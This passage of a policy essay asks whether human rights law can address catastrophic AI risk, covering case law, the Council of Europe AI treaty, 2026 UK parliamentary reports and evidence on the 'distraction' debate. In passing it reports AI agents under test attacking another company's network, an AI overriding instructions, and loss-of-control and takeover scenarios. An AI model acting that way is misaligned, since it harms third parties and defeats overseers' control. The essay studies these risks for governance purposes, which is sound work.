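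A law that covers only harm to individuals could miss a threat to a value. Smuha notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned manipulative systems only where they caused "physical or psychological harm". The final Act refers more broadly to significant harm to a person or a group of persons, but still does not name harm to an election.

Some institutions can protect an election without identifying a voter who was harmed. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election because it judged that manipulation, including the opaque use of AI, had distorted the vote. Critics said the public evidence was thin. Without identifiable victims, the court had to assess the campaign's effect on the whole electorate, and a mistaken annulment would itself have damaged self-government. Voters elected a president in a new election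 in May 2025, so the disruption was reversible.

Human extinction is irreversible, and it leaves no one to make or answer a claim. Each person has a right to life, and if a misaligned AI killed everyone, its developers would probably have breached a duty. But no court could hear the case, and no one could receive compensation.

Counting violations of the right to life also misses much of what extinction would destroy, because no victim's right to life covers the loss of humanity's future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the less deadly war. With a population of 8 billion, the less deadly war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the other would kill only 80 million more.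 Parfit thought those last deaths mattered so much because the survivors could have rebuilt civilisation and had descendants for a very long time.

### Where the line blurs

Many violations of rights can together destroy a value. Equality before the law can survive if police wrongly arrest a few members of a minority and then apologise, but it hardly exists for that minority if every member expects wrongful arrest. No particular number of arrests marks the change. Smuha says that societal harm usually comes from widespread or repeated use of an AI system, which is also the idea behind accumulative risk.

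Even a single violation can threaten a value. Jailing the only serious opposition candidate violates one person's rights, and it may also mean that the election is no longer a real contest. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) points out that a system that isn't especially large can also cause societal harm because of how it interacts with advertisers or commercial media, or because it operates in an area of public importance.

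A catastrophe also violates the rights of everyone it kills. At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025, Sir Desmond Swayne MP asked two academics to rate from one to ten how much they worried about superintelligent AI as a threat to the right to life. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said eleven. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, said four or five.

An event can therefore violate rights and destroy a value at once. The seven points help distinguish the part of a loss that individual claims could repair from the part that would remain even if every victim won in court.

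### Whether societal harm is only individual harm added up

Some people deny that any harm to a society remains once the harm to its members has been counted. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that the community is a "fictitious body" whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". On this view, nothing can be bad for a society unless it is bad for someone, so counting societal harm separately would count the same losses twice. It could also be dangerous, because governments have often sacrificed people to the supposed interests of a nation.

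Smuha's explanation partly supports this objection. She says that society has an interest in equality, but she explains it as an interest people share, whatever their skin colour and whether or not the police use the software on them. A critic could reply that she has found more individual interests but no further interest belonging to society.

Even if every loss falls on someone, the total loss may depend on how the injuries are connected. If the 26,000 Dutch parents had lost just as much through unrelated mistakes by 26,000 different offices, the Dutch public would not have learned that their tax authority, parliament and courts could all fail the same people for years. In the election example, losses that are close to zero for each voter combine to produce a different government.

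Some goods also cannot be divided into individual shares. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of living in a tolerant society, which nobody can enjoy privately while the society around them is intolerant. Bentham's followers can include such goods among individuals' interests, but they cannot then measure the total by adding up the complaints of people injured separately.

Bentham may therefore be right about where value comes from, but that would not show that individual rights are enough to protect it. Many interests are too small, too widely shared or too far in the future to support a personal claim. Environmental law already takes such interests into account. Smuha describes how EU law requires authorities to assess a project's environmental effects before approving it, and lets the public comment without proving an injury. Someone who cares only about individuals can support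 these rules, because individuals benefit from clean air.

### Whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone

So far, people have had a complaint only once something has happened to them, which is too late for an existential risk. If people also have a right not to face certain risks, they would have a complaint before any catastrophe, even if it never came.

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), the philosopher David McCarthy argued that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. But almost everything people do is slightly dangerous to someone. A driver on the way to buy milk puts pedestrians at risk, and a right that forbade this would make ordinary life impossible. McCarthy answered that a right can exist even though it is sometimes permissible to infringe it. The benefits of a road system that pedestrians also use may justify the driver's trip. A company that put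 everyone at risk for its own profit would need a much stronger justification.

John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk that never leads to harm can still leave people worse off, because it reduces their autonomy by taking away safe options. Suppose someone hides traps along one of several paths through a wood. A walker who chooses another path isn't injured, but she has lost the option of taking the first path safely, whether or not she knew about the traps.

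Oberdiek's account fits existential risk in one respect, because nobody can choose a path that avoids it. But it is less clear which options a small risk removes. If an AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person still has a 99% chance of surviving it and can still plan for old age. It is also unclear how high the chance must be before a plan no longer counts as safe. The scientists who ran the first atomic test despite the fear of igniting the atmosphere may also have wronged everyone, even though that danger turned out not to exist.

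If McCarthy or Oberdiek is right, two rows of the table change for existential risk. Everyone alive would be an identifiable person with a claim, and the developers who impose the risk would owe them a duty. That would be a stronger basis for complaint than a claim that arises only after a catastrophe, when no claimants are left, but it would still cover only people who exist.

### People who do not exist yet

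Future people raise a deeper difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived even a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the population consists of different people from those who would otherwise have lived.

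Parfit imagined a community that chooses a cheap but risky energy policy and buries its nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases the waste, which kills thousands of people. Because the policy changed how earlier generations lived, these victims would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the disaster, the policy was not worse for them than never existing.

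The same reasoning applies to a permanent AI-run dictatorship. A woman born two centuries after the takeover owes her existence to it, because under a free government her ancestors would have met other people. If she has friends, enough food and some pleasures, she can't easily say that the takeover made her worse off. Her life may be much less free than the life someone else would have had in her place, but that person never existed and so can't claim to have been harmed.

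One reply is that an act can violate a person's right even if it leaves her better off overall. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, so the refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. Similarly, the woman under the dictatorship might have a right to take part in government, which her rulers would violate every day. This reply works well against her rulers but is less convincing against the people who let the takeover happen two centuries earlier, since they could have respected her right only by preventing her from being born.

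Parfit argued that if the same number of people would live in either of two futures, the one in which people have worse lives is worse, even if it is worse for no one in particular. Extinction needs a further principle, because it changes the number of people who will live, and those it prevents from existing have neither good nor bad lives. Anyone who counts the loss of those possible lives as a reason to prevent extinction is making a claim about the value of the future, and no individual holds a right that corresponds to that claim.

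## Whether human rights law covers catastrophic AI risk

Everyone alive today has a right to life, and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect it by law. It covers killings by police officers and soldiers, and also gives states a positive obligation to protect people from criminals, companies and other private actors. A government could therefore breach the Convention by failing to control a reckless AI developer. Judges have had to decide how much a government must know, and how close the danger must be, before this obligation applies.

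### A real and immediate risk

The European Court of Human Rights gave its best-known answer in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with one of his pupils, Ahmet Osman. The school and the police had known about his disturbing behaviour for months when, in March 1988, he wounded the boy and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. According to the Court, a state fails in its duty to protect someone from another person's crimes if:

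1. The authorities knew, or ought to have known, about a risk to life.
2. The risk was "real and immediate".
3. It threatened an identified individual or individuals.
4. The authorities had the power to take reasonable steps that might have avoided it, and did not take them.

The Court added that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The Osmans lost on this point because they could not identify a moment when the police should have known that the family's lives were in real and immediate danger.

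Suppose a government's testing institute warns that a company's next model has a 1% chance of escaping control within five years and killing millions of people. The government knows about the risk, but nobody can say whom the model would kill. British judges have described an immediate risk as one that is "present and continuing", which hardly fits the risk from a model the company hasn't built yet.

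The low probability of an AI catastrophe might be less of a legal obstacle than the lack of a sound basis for estimating it. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that a hospital had breached a psychiatric patient's right to life by letting her go home on leave. She killed herself the next day. Expert evidence put her risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left and 10% the day after, and the judges considered this high enough to count as a real risk. Psychiatrists had examined her, and their profession had long experience of similar patients. An estimate of the chance that AI will kill millions has no comparable basis, so a court would find it hard to call the risk real even if the number were higher.

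The Court's judgments on dangerous activities are more promising. In April 1993, a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people, almost two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and must inform the public about the risks. This duty applies even if no one knows in advance who will die. A court could plausibly extend it to training frontier AI. But the Court heard the case only because the explosion had killed nine of the applicant's relatives.

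The Court went further in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), which concerned a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people lived and criminals had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades. It found a breach of the right to life under Article 2 without requiring each resident to prove that the pollution had made them ill, and held that scientific uncertainty about its effect on a particular person did not excuse the state. A risk to a large population can therefore engage Article 2, though the waste in Campania was already in the ground and scientists could measure it.

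### An association sues over the climate

Like the more diffuse AI risks, climate change has many causes and endangers nearly everyone. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves.

The Court rejected the four women's complaints. To count as a victim of climate change, a person must be intensely exposed to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection. The judges made this test especially strict because otherwise almost anyone could sue, and the Convention does not allow people to sue on behalf of the general public.

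But they accepted the association's complaint. An association can bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people's rights against such threats, and genuinely represents people at risk, even if those people don't qualify as victims themselves. This partly solves Smuha's threshold problem, in which each person's injury is too small to support a lawsuit.

The Court found that Switzerland had breached the right to respect for private and family life. It read that right as including protection from serious climate harm to people's lives, health and well-being. Switzerland had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions and had missed an earlier reduction target. The association had to prove only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that a better policy would have prevented it. The Court did not decide whether the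 right to life also applied.

If the same reasoning covered AI, an association could sue a government that had no serious plan for controlling dangerous systems. The government might have to set limits on what developers may build, check compliance and update the limits as the technology changes. It could not excuse itself by pointing out that other countries also build AI, since the Court rejected the argument that one country's emissions make too little difference.

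The Court's reasoning on climate change would be hard to extend to catastrophic AI risk. The judges relied on broad scientific agreement, on harm that was already happening and on targets that states had accepted in treaties. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and they have no measure comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide on which to base a target. The Court also stressed that climate change has special features. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it refused to let associations sue on behalf of residents affected by toxic waste, because the reasons for the climate exception did not apply. A group worried about superintelligence would have to persuade the judges to make another exception. It would probably have a better chance with a danger that people can already measure, such as AI agents attacking hospital networks.

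Where people live also limits which states they can sue. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the Court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other states, partly because they lived outside the other states' jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, a person in Lisbon could not sue the United Kingdom for failing to regulate a laboratory in London.

### Weapons and the right to life

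The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, addressed catastrophe more directly in General Comment 36 (2018), its guidance on the right to life. The Committee wrote that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats and can violate the right even if nobody dies.

The Committee then applied this to weapons of mass destruction, especially nuclear weapons. It considers their threat or use incompatible with respect for the right to life, because they can destroy life "on a catastrophic scale". States must also stop such weapons from spreading, including to private groups. A government might therefore fail in this duty if it let anyone use an AI model that could design a pandemic pathogen.

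The Committee says states should not develop or use autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human judgment, unless they have established that using them would comply with the right to life and other international law. This shifts the burden of proof to states. The same rule applied to frontier AI would require a developer to prove its system safe before building it. That would be a large extension, since a general-purpose model is not a weapon. General comments also do not bind states as a treaty does, though they carry authority.

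The Committee has also been more cautious about individual complaints than about general principles. In the 1980s the Netherlands prepared to host American nuclear cruise missiles, and thousands of Dutch citizens complained that this endangered their lives. The Committee rejected their complaint in *E.W. v. the Netherlands* in 1993. It held that they were not victims, because the preparations had neither violated their right to life nor made a violation imminent. People who complained today about the construction of a superintelligence would face the same objection.

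### The first treaty on AI

States adopted the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because the treaty covers more than individual rights, its parties have to act when AI threatens elections, the independence of judges or people's ability to form opinions freely, whether or not anyone can show a personal injury. This duty would cover the manipulated election described earlier, in which no voter could prove that the campaign had changed the result.

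Article 16 requires governments to ensure that the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified, assessed, prevented and reduced. The effort should reflect how severe and how probable the harm is, and where appropriate include testing a system before its first use. Each government must also consider whether to suspend or ban uses that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article doesn't require any ban, but it would give a government worried about loss of control a legal basis for discussing one.

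The treaty's exemptions cover many of the most dangerous uses. A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still obey international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. A head of state who replaced soldiers with AI loyal to one person would be working in these fields. The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with the interests the treaty protects. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that this exception could matter a great deal, since the agents were being tested when they attacked another company.

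Under the Council of Europe's AI treaty, each government can choose between applying the treaty's main duties to private companies and taking other suitable measures. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that the EU filed a declaration on this point when it ratified. Governments report to one another under the treaty, and no international court hears complaints under it.

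The treaty was not yet in force in mid-2026. By July it had 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe. The treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed ratification by three member states and one other signatory. The United Kingdom has signed, and its Parliament's human rights committee wants the government to set a timetable for ratification, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

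### Two warnings in September 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that he did not elaborate. A spokeswoman later mentioned damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and cited the Hugging Face intrusion.

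A week later Türk published an open letter about the race to build more powerful AI. He wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", a phrase broad enough to include many harms that humanity could recover from. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he wants AI's risks and governance judged primarily by their effect on human rights. He lists life, food, privacy, health and security among the rights under threat, and says that AI safety also means protecting institutions and future generations.

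Türk wants countries that host frontier AI companies to verify what the companies' systems can do. He also wants them to make the companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for ways its work could violate people's rights and acts to prevent those violations. He welcomed voluntary restraint by the industry but called it "nowhere near sufficient". He wants the United States and China in particular to align their rules so that neither gains by lowering its standards.

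On the same day as Türk's letter, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee's inquiry began in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, whose study of the conditions that rights depend on was discussed earlier. The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

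Yet the report also addresses catastrophic risk. The committee proposes prohibiting "the development and provision of very powerful AI systems" that risk "widespread and very serious harm, including the capacity to evade effective human control", because of the seriousness of the human rights risks. The passage, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples.

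The proposed ban would cover developing such a system as well as selling it, so the state could act before there was a victim. The committee did not draft a clause, and it wants a public consultation on exactly what to prohibit. It is unclear whether a developer could avoid the ban by showing that its artificial general intelligence stays under control. The right to life would be a more natural basis for banning such systems than equality, privacy and remedy, which do little to justify a ban. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), mentions prohibitions on subliminal techniques and on misuse of profiling or biometric data, but not this ban.

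The committee cited OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI can override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Its chair, Alex Sobel, has also introduced a bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills like this one rarely become law. The bill targets systems that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom, so it relies on national security rather than the rights the committee invoked.

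The government had promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 but had not introduced a dedicated AI bill by the time of the report. It missed the two-month deadline for replying to the committee and responded later in November. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or legal powers for its AI Security Institute, and said it would keep the current framework under review. There is therefore no government bill that could enact the proposed ban. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that Sobel had already criticised a wait-and-see approach, saying it leads governments to notice growing risks too late.

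### Whether rights are enough

In an interview with UN News (2026), Türk argued that human rights should shape how people design and use technology because they use it to exercise power, for good or ill. This argument applies well to an AI-enabled coup, since rights to vote, speak and receive a fair trial exist largely to limit rulers. Human rights also have a practical advantage over a newer idea such as humanity's long-term potential, because most governments have already accepted duties to protect rights, and people who disagree about the ideal future can still agree that nobody should kill them or take away their vote.

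*Öneryıldız* and General Comment 36 both require states to act before people die, so the criticism that rights arrive too late is partly mistaken. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, a June 2026 report by the UN human rights office applied states' duties to the whole life of an AI system, from design onwards. Some duties also do not require an individual victim, as the Swiss association's case and the Framework Convention show.

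The criticism applies much more strongly to courts. The Swiss women first petitioned their government in 2016 and won in Strasbourg more than seven years later. They could still benefit from the judgment because the danger they face grows over decades. A loss of control that took months would be over before a similar case reached its first hearing, and after a successful takeover there might be no independent court to hear it.

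Human rights law is hardest to enforce against the states that matter most, the United States and China. The European Court has no authority over either. The United States has ratified the UN covenant but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. A European government could still regulate AI systems that companies offer in its market, but it could not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training one.

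Human rights law also gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable. A regulator cannot work out from a duty to take reasonable measures whether to stop a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, or one with a 1% chance. The House of Commons' business and technology committee's report on AI safety, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, lists missing definitions of unacceptable harm and missing risk thresholds among ten weaknesses in UK safeguards. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, and a regulator that can pause dangerous training. It bases these proposals on public safety and business confidence, so a government can reach much the same policy without relying on human rights.

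Rights therefore give governments a sound reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they are not a sufficient framework for doing so. Rights need to be backed by legislation that sets limits in advance and by a regulator that can enforce those limits without waiting for a complaint. Even with that backing, they would leave out part of what is at stake, because no one's right to life covers the loss of humanity's future. The judges in the Swiss case worried about burdens on future generations, but the people the association represented were alive.

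## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about rights

Nothing in principle stops a government from protecting people's rights and guarding against an AI catastrophe at the same time. Many critics think that in practice the fear of catastrophe gets in the way. Their reasoning, known as the distraction argument, runs as follows:

1. The public and politicians can attend to only so many problems at once.
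2. Talk of human extinction takes up a large share of the attention they give to AI.
3. Harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears for human existence distract policymakers. The Lords listed cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the more urgent problems, so the critics don't all have the same neglected harms in mind.

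In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that existential risk attracts headlines and so gets more weight than it deserves. They name five present harms that get less attention as a result: biased algorithms, convincing false statements by chatbots, the displacement of human artists, misinformation and threats to privacy. They also see a conflict of interest when executives who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. They still want to discuss existential risk, but propose a "wide-angle lens" that also takes in present harms, the benefits of AI and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war.

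*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) considers how people talk about risk as well as how much they talk about it. It argues that if experts treat risk as a technical property of an AI model, the obvious response is a technical fix, and questions about rights, accountability and remedies for victims get less attention. One of its examples is the US export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend access to its model Fable 5 in June 2026. Officials feared that users could bypass the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Public discussion centred on the model's capabilities, although the government had set out no clear process or standard of evidence for its order.

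Their other example is the Hugging Face intrusion. News reports of a "rogue" agent drew attention away from the choices OpenAI's staff had made in setting up the test, and METR's investigators treated the company's governance as outside their scope. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly warns that AI risk management is heading towards practices that suit large technology companies and their technical staff but do too little to reduce harm.

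The same intrusion also helped people arguing for rights. The UK Parliament's human rights committee, for example, cited it in its September 2026 report. A frightening technical incident can therefore strengthen the case for accountability if someone connects the two.

### What the public worries about

According to the distraction argument, people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, in February and June 2024, and equal numbers of Americans and Britons took part in the second, in May 2024.

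Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what harm AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how the existential headlines shifted these ratings.

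| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, because testing many makes some chance findings likely. Only three results were still statistically significant: both increases for existential harm and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm. So in the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was *more* capable of causing immediate harm.

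The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harm. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their title. They also found that people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, whichever headlines they had read.

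These ratings do not fully test the idea that attention is limited, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a voter who will write to her representative about only one issue has to choose. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years, and the experiments took place long before the warnings and incidents of summer 2026.

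Warnings about extinction do not seem to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the strongest. The paper recommends campaigning on these everyday concerns to build public demand for measures that would also reduce larger risks. If that worked, attention to present harms would help prevent catastrophes.

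### What the news covers

The risk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects if it filled the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news coverage in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to find articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. They found 16,312 such articles, some in more than one category.

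| Category | Share of articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, deception, political manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, violent content |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment |
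| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining |

Articles on legal and rights-related harm outnumbered those on existential harm by more than four to one. Privacy appeared in 13.6% of articles and discrimination in 13.0%, each nearly twice the share that covered existential harm. That share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa.

The exact figures are uncertain. Allaham and colleagues checked the model's sorting against their own on 1,060 examples and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Errors of this size could change the existential share by a few percentage points but would be unlikely to eliminate a fourfold difference.

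Counting articles also ignores their prominence, so a front-page story about extinction counts the same as a short item about a privacy fine. Domino and Weedon say that warnings of catastrophe dominated mainstream discussion of AI risk in September 2026, almost two years after the news study ended. They may be right, but they give no figures. The claim that extinction takes up a large share of attention looks wrong for the period researchers have measured, at least in the press.

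### What experts rank highest

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity of only those risks, out of 24, that they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

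Assuming no new precautions, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These differences are too small for the order to be meaningful.

Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%.

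Future catastrophes and present harms overlap in these rankings. Jecker and colleagues say that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about harms such as false information, yet the experts ranked false information among the five most severe risks. The severity scale included damage to civil rights, privacy and democracy as well as deaths and financial losses, so an expert could rate a risk as catastrophic without expecting anyone to die.

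The study is somewhat relevant to Domino and Weedon's complaint about accountability. Experts judged that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, while developers, governments and regulators had the most responsibility to act. The study concludes that vulnerable people have little recourse without mechanisms such as enforceable standards and liability rules. This problem applies to severe risks as much as to wrongful loan refusals.

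A ranking by severity cannot show how much attention each risk now gets, or how much money it should get. The study did not cover which risks would be cheapest or easiest to reduce. People who already worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part.

### Money, staff and legislative time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes public concern and news coverage from money, staff and hours of parliamentary debate. A legislature could spend a year on superintelligence while voters worried about their jobs. The paper takes the survey experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions.

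Suppose a regulator has 100 people working on discrimination and privacy. If it moves 20 of them to a new unit on catastrophic risk, rights work loses a fifth of its staff. But if alarm about catastrophe persuades parliament to fund 30 new posts, 20 for the new unit and 10 for rights, rights work grows to 110 people, even though its share of the total falls from 100% to about 85%. A falling share therefore does not prove that concern about catastrophe has crowded out rights work. Whether it has depends on how many people would have worked on rights if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

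Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms and found little. Private investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They doubt that companies would promote such talk to avoid regulation, since it gives politicians a reason to regulate. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They also cite a 2023 review which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding.

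This evidence is suggestive at best. Those organisations kept their funding but might otherwise have received more. The governor also signed a law on frontier AI a year after his veto. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible.

The trade-off is clearest in philanthropy. A donor who gives €1 million to research on AI takeover cannot give that money to legal aid. Jecker and colleagues point out that MacAskill, a leading advocate of giving priority to the long-term future, concedes that this view favours moving resources away from present problems such as global poverty. It is unknown whether donors to AI takeover research would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination or privacy.

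### Shared causes and the scope of AI safety

If present harms and catastrophes have the same causes, work on one may help with the other. In Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulative risk, discrimination and intrusive data collection are among the harms that weaken a society until a shock destroys it. If the theory is right, protecting rights would help prevent catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the shared causes are partly technical. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained such material. They also describe some catastrophes as larger versions of harms that researchers already study, and give the example of AI permanently depriving people of political power by undermining democracy.

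Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI safety should include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI. In practice, many researchers and organisations reserve the term for work on catastrophes caused by future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this narrower definition because it affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. They want researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophe to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

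They compare three imaginary research communities to show that their broad definition would reduce harm the most. One chooses projects purely by how much harm they would likely prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and a third accepts only projects that use engineering methods. The first community should prevent more harm because it has more projects to choose from. It can still put catastrophe first if that work turns out to be the most valuable.

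This is almost true by definition, since the broader community always chooses well. Real funders would have to compare a small chance of extinction with thousands of wrongful loan refusals, and they disagree about how. A merged team could also neglect whichever subject its managers cared about less, and outsiders might notice that less easily than the closure of a separate team.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that some questions about AI are not mainly about reducing harm. These include questions about accountability, which they connect with justice for people AI has harmed, and about the legitimacy of those who hold power. Their broad definition therefore leaves out much of what Domino and Weedon say people neglect. For example, a unified safety team could make lending software less biased without offering anything to the applicants the software had already wronged.

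### Measures that serve both aims

Catastrophic risks and risks to individual rights may need different remedies even when they share a cause. Developers can use the same method, filtering training text, to remove hateful material or dangerous scientific information, but removing one leaves the other in place. The table sorts some measures by what they could plausibly achieve.

| Measure | Effect on present violations of rights | Effect on catastrophic risk |
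|---|---|---|
| Independent audits throughout a system's life | Can reveal discrimination and privacy breaches | Can reveal dangerous capabilities and weak controls |
| Research into how models reach their answers | Can show whether a model relies on ethnicity | Might show whether a model is deceiving its overseers |
| Liability rules and compulsory insurance | Give victims a source of compensation and developers a reason for care | Give developers a reason for care, though no insurer could pay for extinction |
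| Removing biased text from training data | Can reduce discrimination | Little or none |
| Explanations and appeals for people whom AI has refused a loan or benefit | Let people challenge a decision | Little or none |
| Licences for models that need very large amounts of computing power to train | Little, because most hiring and lending software is too small to need one | Let a regulator stop a dangerous project before training |

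Liability is less useful against catastrophe than it first appears. A company that expects to go bankrupt after causing £1 billion in damage has little financial reason to prevent £100 billion in damage, unless the law makes it buy insurance or meet safety standards beforehand.

Crowding out seems most likely among staff who could work on either rights or catastrophic risk. For example, an engineer who can examine the inside of a large model might spend the month looking for racial bias or for signs of deception. But a caseworker who hears appeals against benefit decisions would be little use in a laboratory that tests for loss of control, so moving her there would harm rights without making a catastrophe less likely.

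## Whether preventing a catastrophe can justify limiting rights

Moving a caseworker to a safety laboratory harms rights through neglect. A government might also limit rights on purpose, for example by reading everyone's conversations with chatbots to find the few people trying to build a weapon. Whether this is justified depends partly on how much weight a right has against preventing a very large harm.

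### How much a right can withstand

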